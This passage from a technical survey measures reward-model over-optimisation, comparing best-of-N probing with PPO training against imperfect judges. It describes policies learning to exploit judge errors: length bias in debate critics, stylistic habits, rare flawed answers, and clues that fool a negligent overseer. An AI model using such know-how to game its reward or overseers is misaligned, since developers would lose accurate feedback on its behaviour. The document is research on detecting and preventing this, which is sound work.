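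Agreement between several strong models is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, carry about as much information as two independent votes. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take planted shortcuts, two strong models agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also labeled 23 of the cases where the models agreed, and confirmed the models' verdict in 18. The researchers had picked these cases for their difficulty, so the usual error rate is probably lower.

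A panel of stronger models can still reveal a good deal about a weak judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses judges that check an answer against a list of criteria. Its exploitation rate is the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that the panel rejects. On medical prompts with a weak judge, the rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, and the pattern was similar for three sizes of policy. The panel also misses some errors, so the real share could be higher.

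An answer key is the better choice when one exists, along with a hand check of a few hundred answers from late in the run, when the format may have drifted. If there is no answer key, a stronger model can score every checkpoint while people rate a sample of answers, especially those from the end of training.

### A reward model in place of people

Before October 2022, researchers had often noticed over-optimisation but had not measured it carefully, because human ratings cost too much. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they treated as the gold standard. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer that the gold-standard model scored higher counted as the better one. They trained the judges on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and tested them on the rest.

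The judges had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of them, once with PPO and once with best-of-N, and scored the results with the large model. They expressed scores in standard deviations of the gold scores, with the starting policy's average set to zero.

This design treats the gold standard, a large reward model, as right by definition. The experiment measures how far a judge departs from that model, but not how far the model departs from people. One of the published examples shows the second gap. The prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A judge with 12 million parameters gave the right answer, "A sponge", a score of 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 30,000 answers, the judge gave its highest score, 0.95, to one about a pothole. The gold model gave that answer 0.55,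 so it also scored it above the right answer.

Scores on a single prompt vary erratically. For the same riddle, the answer that the judge scored highest out of 100 was about a tornado, and the gold model gave it −0.34. The curves are smooth only when scores are averaged over many prompts.

### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, and R the average gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

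- best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The logarithm is natural, and each method and judge has its own a and b. Roughly, a sets how steeply the gain climbs at first, and b sets how soon it turns down. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with N up to 60,000, about 10 nats. They tested the reinforcement learning curve less strictly, by fitting it to the early part of each run and comparing it with the rest, and it passed. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the start.

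Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is a − 2b·d, which gives d = a/(2b) and a gain of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b. It vanishes when log d = a/b − 1, that is, at

d = exp(a/b − 1),

and putting this back into the formula gives a gain of b·d.

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, values chosen for illustration, the peak is at d = exp(2), or about 7.4. The KL divergence there is about 55 nats, and the gain is 0.2 × 7.4, or about 1.5 standard deviations. Lowering b by a quarter, to 0.15, moves the peak to d = exp(3), or about 20. The KL divergence rises to about 400 nats, and the gain doubles to about 3. Because a modest error in b shifts the predicted peak so much, a tester cannot reliably predict the peak from the early part of a run and has to train past it.

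The curve is also lopsided, so a developer who stops somewhat early loses little of the possible gain. Whatever the values of a and b, a PPO run that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence has 85% of the maximum gain, while one that continues to four times the peak's KL has only 61%.

The rise and fall in true quality is well established, but the exact formula for it is less certain. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) fitted the formula to DPO and two similar methods, which learn from preferences without a separate judge. They measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-N, fitted about equally well. The data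 therefore do not single out one formula, and the position of the peak depends on which one is used.

### What a larger judge or more data changes

With PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for judges of every size, while b fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the judge's parameter count increased. With best-of-N, both coefficients changed with judge size.

At 1 nat, log d is zero, so the formula gives a gain of a for every judge. With the numbers above, the judges with b = 0.2 and b = 0.15 both have gains of 0.6 at that point, but at 55 nats their gains are 1.5 and 2.2. A run that stops early in the climb would therefore show hardly any difference between a judge that is about to fail and one that could withstand several times as much training.

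More training data also helped, though less regularly. A judge trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance, and larger judges needed nearly as many to do much better. On a measure of prediction error where guessing gives 0.693, a judge trained once on 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686. Repeating the same comparisons barely helped, with four passes reaching only 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reached 0.655. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two judges with the same prediction error withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached it through size or data. All their judges learned from the same gold model, so this finding doesn't show that accuracy tests work for judges from different sources.

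### How the training data limit the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For a judge trained on M comparisons and a policy allowed a KL divergence of K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The argument treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of n draws lies on average about σ·√(2·log n) above the mean. Always picking the best of n moves the policy by roughly log n nats, so a budget of K nats allows a gain of at most σ·√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in the model, carry no information about any others. Only a fraction p of those answers suits a given prompt, and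 a policy can at best find the best of these. The exact upper bound is σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each judge, they tried best-of-N with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. A curve of the form a + b·√(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks (R² of 0.970 to 0.992). When they added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the curve still explained about 95 to 96%.

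The fit is impressive, but it barely distinguishes the square root of log M from log M itself. The two did equally well for the smallest judge, and the square root did only slightly better for the two larger ones. Each added prompt brought 300 comparisons, so the judge with 600 comparisons was trained on two prompts and the one with 300,000 on a thousand. Part of the gain may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The search also ended at N = 8,192, about 8 nats, so a judge whose real peak lay further out would have been assigned too low a value.

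If the formula holds, extra optimisation soon stops helping, and the benefit of extra data grows very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%, from 2.5 to 3.6. In theory, a developer with 300,000 comparisons should stop at roughly 13 nats at most, because optimising further would mainly select for the judge's mistakes.

That number can't serve as a stopping rule for a PPO run. Aouad and colleagues fitted their curves to best-of-N and to policy tilting, which reweights a fixed pool of answers by exp(score/β) to approximate the ideal solution of the KL-penalised problem. They did not train a policy, which they leave to future work. Their upper bound on the gain applies to any policy within their model, however it was produced. But PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a PPO policy at 13 nats may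 still be improving. The formula also can't be applied to a language model that gives verdicts from a prompt, because such a judge has no M.

The theory also assumes that whoever collects the comparisons doesn't know which answers are good. Under that assumption, adding 1,000 pairs to 300,000 would have almost no effect. Bukharin and colleagues broke the assumption by using an attack on the judge to select adversarial pairs, and about 1,000 of these made a clear difference. The slow growth of √(log M) is therefore not a reason to avoid repairing a judge with examples from a stress test.

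### Measures for judges that answer yes or no

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the simplest comparison is between the share of answers it accepts and the share that is correct. Zhou splits the gap between them into two parts:

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate,

where the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy. If the policy solves 90% of the problems, even a judge that accepts everything shows a gap of only 10 percentage points, so a small gap on easy problems is no evidence of a good judge.

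The false-positive rate itself has no such ceiling, but judges start from different levels. Wang therefore uses the fooled fraction,

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR is the current false-positive rate and FPR₀ the rate before training. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. For a judge with 3 billion parameters and a policy with 0.5 billion, the rate went from 0.265 to 0.86, so

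h = (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) = 0.595 / 0.735 ≈ 0.81.

Against the same policy, the rate for a judge half that size rose from 0.449 to 0.99. This increase of 0.54 is smaller than the larger judge's 0.595 only because the smaller judge's rate had less room to rise. Its fooled fraction of 0.98 correctly identifies it as the worse judge.

These judges return a graded score, so Wang set the cut-off for acceptance at the score that 80% of correct answers reached before training, and kept it fixed throughout the run. Onset was the first point at which h reached a threshold in two successive windows of five steps. The estimated onset depends heavily on that threshold. Against a 7-billion-parameter judge, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached h = 0.3 after about 49 steps. For a threshold of 0.5, the estimate is 192 steps, and three of the four runs never reached that threshold because h levelled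 off at about 0.37.

The fooled fraction can rise even when the judge accepts no more wrong answers than before. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are wrong, 30 blatantly and 30 subtly, and the judge rejects all the blatant errors but accepts 20 of the subtle ones. The false-positive rate is 20/60, or 33%. If the policy then learns to avoid the blatant errors and nothing else changes, the rate becomes 20/30, or 67%, and h is 0.5. This effect can explain only part of the rise in Wang's runs. For the 3-billion-parameter judge, accepted wrong answers made up about 20% of all the policy's answers at the start. With a false-positive rate of 0.86, they would make up 52% even at the highest accuracy the policy reached in training, 39%.

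Lyu and colleagues avoid the problem by counting accepted wrong answers of a given kind as a share of all answers. They record exploitation once this share is at least five percentage points above its starting value at two evaluations in a row. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) divides instead by the number of rewarded answers, and calls the result the hack fraction. If a judge accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, about 5% of the rewards go to wrong answers when the policy is right 90% of the time, and 67% do when it is right 20% of the time. The false-positive rate is 50% in both cases, but in the second, training mostly reinforces errors.

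To sum up a judge's verdicts in one number, testers can use the Matthews correlation. With TP for correct answers accepted, FP for wrong answers accepted, TN for wrong answers rejected and FN for correct answers rejected, it is

(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The correlation is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Before the policy was trained, Zhou's 4-billion-parameter judge accepted about 201 of every 209 correct answers and 515 of 791 wrong ones, a correlation of 0.28. Afterwards it accepted about 195 of 202 correct answers and 723 of 798 wrong ones, and the correlation fell to 0.09. The judge accepted nearly all the correct answers both times, so the decline came entirely from false positives.

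The Matthews correlation also depends on how often the policy is right. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones scores 0.70 when half the answers are correct, but only 0.36 when 5% are. The policy's accuracy changes during training, so the correlation can fall even if the judge's error rates stay the same. The difference between the two acceptance rates, 0.7 in this example, does not depend on the policy's accuracy. Gupta and Joshi explain that random judge errors weaken the training signal by multiplying it by this difference. The safest approach is to plot the two acceptance rates separately and use the correlation only to compare judges on one fixed set of answers.

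Accuracy also depends on how the tester draws the answers. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang's larger policy had gained 23 percentage points in accuracy when it sampled answers in proportion to their probability. When it always chose the most probable token, the gain was 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured, which a tester who recorded only sampled answers would have mistaken for learning.

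### Estimating KL divergence from samples

The KL divergence of the trained policy π from the starting policy π₀ is the average of

log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)

over answers y that π writes. Nobody can list every possible answer, so the tester lets the trained policy write a few hundred, adds up the difference in log-probability over the tokens of each, and takes the mean.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Suppose an answer is a single word, "yes" or "no", and training has raised the probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 0.5. A sampled "yes" contributes log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 and a sampled "no" contributes log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. The true divergence is their average, 0.51, but any single sample is far off, and a "no" gives a negative value even though a divergence cannot be negative.

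*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) offers a less noisy method. At each position of a sampled answer, it averages over every token the policy could have chosen, instead of using only the one it chose. In the example, this gives 0.51 every time. The paper proves that the estimate is unbiased and never has higher variance than the ordinary one. Both models compute these probabilities anyway, although storing them for the whole vocabulary takes memory.

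Both methods require answers sampled from the policy's own probabilities. Wang's first eight runs recorded the divergence only on answers made by always choosing the most probable token, which is a different quantity. The estimates also add up over tokens, so a policy can appear to have moved further just because it writes longer answers.

### Steps, KL divergence or judge's score

Training steps are the easiest axis to record, and they measure how much training an attack takes. But their meaning depends on the learning rate, the batch size and how sharply the judge's scores separate good answers from bad. A judge that gives nearly the same score to every answer gives the policy little to learn from, and may appear robust only because training against it is slow.

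KL divergence corrects for how fast the policy changes. In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. But KL counts every change in the policy's output, including changes that affect neither the judge's score nor the gold standard, and a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

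Putting the judge's own score on the x-axis comes closest to a developer's situation, since in ordinary training that score is the only one they can track. Plotting the gold-standard score against it shows how much of a reported gain is real. Judges use different scales, so their scores need rescaling first, as Gao and colleagues did.

Suppose the gold score peaks at step 100 and a KL divergence of 16 nats when the policy is trained against judge A, and at step 150 and 9 nats when it is trained against judge B. Judge B looks more robust if we measure by training steps, but judge A does if we measure by KL divergence. If the gold score has risen by 0.8 at both peaks, while judge A's score has risen by 1 and judge B's by 2, then 80% of the increase in judge A's score is real, compared with only 40% for judge B.

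Wang found a conflict of this kind when comparing two policies against the 7-billion-parameter judge. The larger policy reached h = 0.5 in less than half as many steps as the smaller one, but the two were about equal at h = 0.3 in both steps and KL divergence, so Wang did not accept the first result as a real difference. In a more reliable comparison, the larger policy needed 2.6 times as many steps and 2.3 times as much KL divergence to reach h = 0.3 against the 7-billion-parameter judge as the smaller policy did against the 3-billion-parameter one.

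The height of the gold curve's peak doesn't depend on the choice of horizontal axis, so it is the most convenient figure for comparing judges that face the same starting policy. But it is biased upwards because the tester picks the highest of many noisy readings. With 200 test problems, as in Wang's runs, one reading of accuracy has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent readings would on average be about 6 points too high, even if the policy never changed. Readings on the same problems tend to have correlated errors, which makes the bias smaller. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh problems removes the bias.

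## How PPO differs from best-of-N probing

A tester can also stress-test a judge without training, by running best-of-N on the unchanged starting policy. A larger N applies more pressure, and a gold score that falls as N grows is a sign of over-optimisation. The method needs no learning rate, value model or access to the policy's weights, but it cannot find a flaw in the judge that the starting policy's outputs never expose.

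### One pool of answers for every N

Drawing fresh answers for each value of N would be wasteful. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses an estimator that gets the whole curve from one pool. The tester draws m answers to a prompt and sorts them by the judge's score, lowest first. If we picked N of the m at random, the answer in position i would be the best of them with probability

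C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(m, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting each answer's gold score by this probability and adding up gives the expected gold score of best-of-N. With a pool of four and N = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

In a pool of 1,000 answers with N = 64, the 100 answers the judge scores highest carry about 99.9% of the weight. If people supply the gold standard, they can rate those 100 and skip the rest.

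### How far best-of-N moves the policy

Picking the best of N is equivalent to sampling once from a different policy, and the usual formula for that policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the starting policy can be derived by describing each answer by u, the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of N such values has the density N·u^(N−1), so the divergence is the average of log N + (N − 1)·log u under that density. The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

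The result is 1.8 nats for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000, and 10.0 for N = 60,000. Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many answers.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As N grows, best-of-N almost always returns the better output, and the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula's value is 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and keeps growing with N.

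The formula fails there because the same output turns up repeatedly. If no answer has a probability above δ, and all scores differ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For long answers, each with a probability below one in a trillion, the error at N = 1,000 is at most about two millionths of a nat. The error can be large for one-word answers, and in such cases Beirami and colleagues estimate the divergence from the probability that the starting policy gives to the winning answer.

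Tied scores also make the formula overestimate the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound without requiring every answer to have a different score. Suppose a judge only outputs yes or no, and accepts 60% of the starting policy's answers. Best-of-N with random tie-breaking can at best return a random accepted answer, so the divergence stays below log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, however large N is. Raising N from 16 to 1,000 would add practically no pressure. The tester needs a graded score, such as the relative weight the judge gives to "yes" and "no".

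### One rare flaw under both methods

Suppose the starting policy produces one kind of worthless answer once in 10,000 tries, and the judge scores it one point above all other answers, whose scores are nearly identical. Best-of-N returns this worthless answer whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens on a fraction 1 − 0.9999^N of prompts. If PPO reaches the ideal solution of its KL-penalised problem, it multiplies the probability of the worthless answer by exp(1/β) relative to the others.

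| Method | KL divergence | Answers with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 3.2 nats | 0.6% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 nats | 9.5% |
| Best-of-60,000 | 10.0 nats | 99.8% |
| Ideal penalised policy, β = 0.2 | 0.06 nats | 1.5% |
| Ideal penalised policy, β = 0.1 | 5.7 nats | 69% |
| Ideal penalised policy, β = 0.05 | 9.2 nats | almost 100% |

At nearly the same divergence, the ideal policy with β = 0.1 shows the flaw seven times as often as best-of-1,000. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. On the nine prompts in ten where the flaw doesn't appear, it still selects a response based on differences in the last decimal places, which adds divergence without revealing anything. The penalised policy responds to the size of the gap between scores, so it ignores trivial differences and concentrates on the flaw.

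When a flaw raises the score only slightly, however, best-of-N finds it more often than PPO does. If the judge scored the worthless answer above all the others, but by only 0.01, best-of-1,000 would still return it on 9.5% of prompts, as before. The ideal policy with β = 0.1 would produce it in 0.011% of answers, hardly more often than the starting policy. The ideal policy's behavior is also very sensitive to β. With a gap of one point, the worthless answer makes up more than half of all answers only when β is below about 1/log(10,000), or 0.11, so 0.1 is just low enough.

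Soft best-of-N, a variant studied by Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, lets a tester estimate the ideal penalised policy without training. It picks one of the N answers at random, with weights proportional to exp(score/β), and approaches the ideal policy as N grows. If a pool of 10,000 answers contains one flawed answer, that answer has a weight of about 22,000 against 9,999 for all the others together, so it has a 69% chance of being selected. But when the starting policy produces the flaw once in 10,000 answers on average, 37% of pools that size don't contain it. Aminian and colleagues describe this limit in terms of coverage, meaning that the starting policy must put enough probability on the high-scoring answers. By their measure, a policy that produced only the flaw would have a coverage constant of 10,000, which is also roughly how many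 answers the tester has to draw to see the flaw.

An actual PPO run also has to find the flaw by sampling. At 256 answers a step, it samples a flawed answer about once in 39 steps, or four times in 150 steps if the flaw stays equally rare. How fast the flaw spreads then depends on how much each of these samples changes the policy. If each one makes the flaw 20% more common and other updates leave it alone, the flaw needs about 230 steps to reach 1% of answers, because the first few samples are dozens of steps apart. From there it could spread within a few dozen steps. A run of 150 steps would end too early to show this, and its average scores would look normal. If five tokens set the flawed answer apart and each became 20% more likely, the whole answer would become 2.5 times as common with each sample, and would reach 1% in about 65 steps.

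PPO can therefore also miss a rare flaw. In both methods, the chance of finding a flaw depends on its exposure, which is the rate at which the starting policy produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. A tester can at least save every training answer and read those with the highest scores, since the three or four flawed ones appear before the flaw is visible in the training curves.

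### What repeated updates add

In best-of-N, every answer comes from the starting policy. PPO samples each batch from a policy that earlier updates have changed, so small gains add up.

Suppose a judge adds a little to the score for each of ten stylistic habits, and the starting policy shows each habit independently in one answer out of ten. All ten occur together in one answer in ten billion. The best of 1,000 answers will usually have five of the habits, and the best of 60,000 will usually have six or seven. In a PPO batch of 256, about 26 answers show any given habit, so each update can reinforce all ten separately. Once training has raised every habit to 90% of answers, about 35% of answers have all ten, and the policy is 17.6 nats from where it started. According to the formula, best-of-N would need more than 100 million answers per prompt to move that far.

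This works only if the judge also raises the score when just some of the ten habits appear. If the score rose only when all ten appeared together, PPO would have nothing to reinforce and would miss the flaw, just as best-of-N does.

Length can grow in this way during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker, frozen judge deciding whether each solution was right. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost all prompts. They attribute this to the judge's bias towards long texts. Their training algorithm is proprietary, but PPO should allow the same growth because it also draws each batch from the updated policy. Sampling from the untrained critic would have shown the bias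 only within the range of lengths the critic already wrote.

In PPO, an update that makes a trick more likely on one prompt usually makes it more likely on others too, whereas best-of-N starts afresh on every prompt. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that tricks generalise well. When they cut the number of training problems to a fifth, the policy trained on an answer key did much better on those problems than on new ones. For the policy trained on the judge's score, the gap in reward between training problems and new ones widened only a little. Convincing the judge evidently generalised more easily than solving problems. The researchers suggest that the judge's exploitable errors are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

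A fix for over-optimisation can work under best-of-N but fail under PPO, so testing with best-of-N alone can make a judge look safe to train against when it isn't. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* combined five reward models in two cautious ways, by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. Under best-of-N, the gold score did not start to fall even at 12,500 answers per prompt, or 8.4 nats. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the same combinations still led to over-optimisation, though less than a single reward model did. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it.

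### The same gain at a much higher KL

Gao and colleagues ran both methods against the same judges and found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N before the gold score peaks, and again as it falls. They attribute this to where each method searches. Best-of-N stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with log N. Each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, so drift accumulates, and much of it may have nothing to do with the score.

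The penalised policy in the rare-flaw table got more from each nat than best-of-N did because it is the ideal solution, which by definition has the highest possible average judge's score for its divergence. Real PPO runs are far from that ideal, and those of Gao and colleagues had no KL penalty to discourage useless drift. Beirami and colleagues cite later theory in which best-of-N comes close to the ideal trade-off between score and divergence. So PPO's extra KL comes from training by many noisy updates, and a better-tuned run might need less.

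We therefore can't use KL divergence to tell whether PPO or best-of-N has put more pressure on a judge. The two methods' KL scales are far apart. For example, some of Huang and colleagues' policies drifted 50 nats or more, while best-of-N would need about 10^22 answers per prompt to reach 50 nats.

When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the judge's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. This is the best argument for using best-of-N as a preview of PPO that takes less compute. If a one-point rise in the judge's score comes with half a point of real gain under best-of-N, PPO will probably show a similar gain at that score. But at first PPO needed a larger rise in the judge's score for the same gain in gold score, and it later peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-N. A tester using best-of-N would therefore have been slightly too optimistic about early training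 and too pessimistic about the best policy training could produce.

### A case where best-of-N exploited more

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* reports that best-of-N was the stronger attack, contrary to what the results so far have suggested. The experiment uses a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The board has six good words and four bad ones, and the player gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guessed.

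A second program, the overseer, acts as the judge. A sound overseer computes the true score, while a negligent one ignores two of the four bad words and so sometimes scores a clue too high. The project trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with adapters to write clues that the overseer scores highly. It used RLOO, a relative of PPO that has no value model, which was more stable there than any version of PPO. For comparison, a best-of-N "oracle" drew random clues from the distribution on which the model had been fine-tuned before this training, and kept the one with the highest reward. Some runs added an adversarial incentive, which lowered the reward for clues that a sound overseer would score highly.

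The oracle results below are for the value of N at which its true scores were on average closest to the trained model's.

| Overseer | Score | Trained model | Best-of-N oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | True | 3.29 | 3.09 |
| Negligent | True | 2.78 | 2.16 |
| Negligent | Overseer's | 4.22 | 4.16 |
| Negligent, adversarial incentive | True | 1.73 | 1.12 |
| Negligent, adversarial incentive | Overseer's | 4.00 | 3.83 |

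The oracle's true score was 0.93 lower with the negligent overseer than with the sound one, while the trained model's was only 0.51 lower. The overseer rated the two almost equally, even though the oracle played much worse. Results were similar for an overseer that underweighted two bad words instead of ignoring them.

The write-up doesn't settle the cause but suggests that the oracle may be fitting noise in the program that measures similarity. This is plausible because the oracle submits every candidate clue to the overseer on the current board and can pick one that works there by chance. The trained model gets no feedback on a new board before it gives its clue, so it can only use errors it has learned to predict, and a policy trained with PPO would be limited in the same way.

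Two features of the experiment favour the oracle. The distribution it sampled from contained only 3,587 different clues, so sampling could reach most of what repeated updates could. The training runs also hadn't fully converged, and longer ones might have exploited the overseer more. Still, the result is a reason not to treat best-of-N as a lower bound on how much training will exploit a judge. Best-of-N can exaggerate the danger when the judge makes one-off errors on individual answers, and understate it when the errors follow a pattern that a policy can learn.

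### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, by Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), uses best-of-N to predict the effects of training. Like the experiment of Kenton and colleagues, it studies debate, in this case between a proposer and a critic before a weaker judge. Before starting a training run, the group wanted to know which rounds of the debate keep the proposer honest.

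For each question, the proposer writes 50 answers, the critic writes 50 critiques of each answer, and in the longest version the proposer writes 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge gives every exchange a graded score. The calculation first finds each answer's expected score when the critic picks the most damaging of several critiques. The proposer then picks the answer with the highest expected score from several answers. Because the pool is fixed, the group can increase the pressure on one player while holding the other constant, which is hard to do in training.

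On programming problems, selecting answers by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but solve fewer problems. On visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic removed the decline on the programming problems. Also optimising the critic made no detectable difference. However, there were 28 questions in all and the estimates were noisier under stronger selection, so a small effect would have gone undetected.

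Arcadia Alignment gives two reasons to trust best-of-N probing. First, over-optimisation sometimes appeared with as few as ten answers, so the method applies enough optimisation pressure to matter. Second, the proposer's win rate moved by more than 20 percentage points as N grew, far more than one step of reinforcement learning would move it. Citing Gao and colleagues, the group also expects the slope of true quality against the judge's score, but not the height of the curve, to carry over to training.

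It calls success under best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for success in training. The evidence that it is not sufficient is strong, above all the ensembles that passed best-of-N but failed under PPO. Whether it is necessary is more doubtful, because in the word game, best-of-N exploited an overseer on which training did less damage.

The group also notes that best-of-N, its stand-in for training, cannot show tricks that carry over from question to question, whereas training might select for a trick that works on all of them. Kenton and colleagues cite this work and reply that the main benefit of debate emerges over the course of training. In their runs, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without. The larger benefit came after the peak, when accuracy held up with a critic and declined without one. A best-of-N test that stops at N = 20 may cover only the stage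 at which accuracy is similar with and without a critic. The comparison does not show whether the critic needs training, because the alternative had no critic at all.

### Cost and choice of method

For the same number of samples, PPO and best-of-N use the same amount of compute to write and judge answers. A PPO run of 300 steps with 256 answers each uses 76,800 answers, enough for best-of-64 on 1,200 prompts or best-of-1,000 on about 77. PPO also has to train the policy. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, this brings its total compute to about three times that of best-of-N, by the rough count of operations used earlier. The difference in running time can be much smaller. In one of the set-ups that Santacroce and colleagues timed, the weight update added less than a tenth to the running time.

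Best-of-N saves more compute when a tester compares several judges, because each judge can score the same pool of answers from the starting policy. PPO has to train a new policy for each judge and random seed, so comparing five judges on three seeds each takes fifteen runs. Best-of-N also works on models available only through a paid API, and Arcadia Alignment used it this way with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

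Best-of-N takes a lot of compute when N is large. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Its PPO runs of 3,000 steps, with 256 answers per batch, needed at most 768,000 answers, about a sixteenth as many, and moved the policy much further. Nested sampling takes even more compute. Arcadia Alignment's longest debates needed about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question.

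Best-of-N is the natural first test. It suffices when the judge will only choose among sampled answers, because the test then matches how the judge will be used. It is also good for comparing several judges quickly and for finding flaws that the starting policy exposes at least once in a few thousand answers. If the gold score falls as N grows, the tester should read the winning answers before rejecting the judge. If the winners share a habit across many prompts, a policy trained against the judge would probably learn to exploit the same flaw, but it may not if each winner scored well for a different accidental reason.

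A judge that passes best-of-N probing still needs a PPO run if it will supply the reward in training, because best-of-N reveals little about habits that grow in small steps or spread between prompts. It also helps to combine the two methods by drawing a few hundred answers per prompt from a saved PPO checkpoint. That policy has already moved towards the judge's errors, so its answers can expose flaws that were out of reach from the starting policy and that it had not yet learned to exploit.

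## What training against language-model judges has found

The ensembles that passed best-of-N but failed under PPO were ensembles of reward models. In three 2026 studies that used frozen language models as judges instead, training raised the judge's score well beyond any real improvement.

| | Liu and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | GRPO | Proprietary | GRPO |
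| Task | General requests | Competition mathematics | Grade-school mathematics |
| Policy | Three models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Two models, 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters |
| Judge | Qwen3, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly fine-tuned | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Eight models, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, not fine-tuned |
| Gold standard | gpt-oss-120b | Answer key | Answer key |

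None of the three papers reports using PPO. Gao and colleagues found that the judge's score and true quality also diverged under PPO, so the general pattern should hold, though the policy may start exploiting the judge at a different training step.

### Judges that imitate a larger model

Liu and colleagues used grades from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as their standard of quality. It graded answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to predict these grades. Some of these judges output a grade immediately. The reasoning judges learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its grades, and a further round of training with GRPO mainly reduced their formatting errors.

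The policies trained for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b graded their answers to 1,000 new prompts during training. Whole-number grades make a coarse reward, so the reward was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If the judge put 60% on grade 8 and 40% on grade 7, the reward was 7.6.

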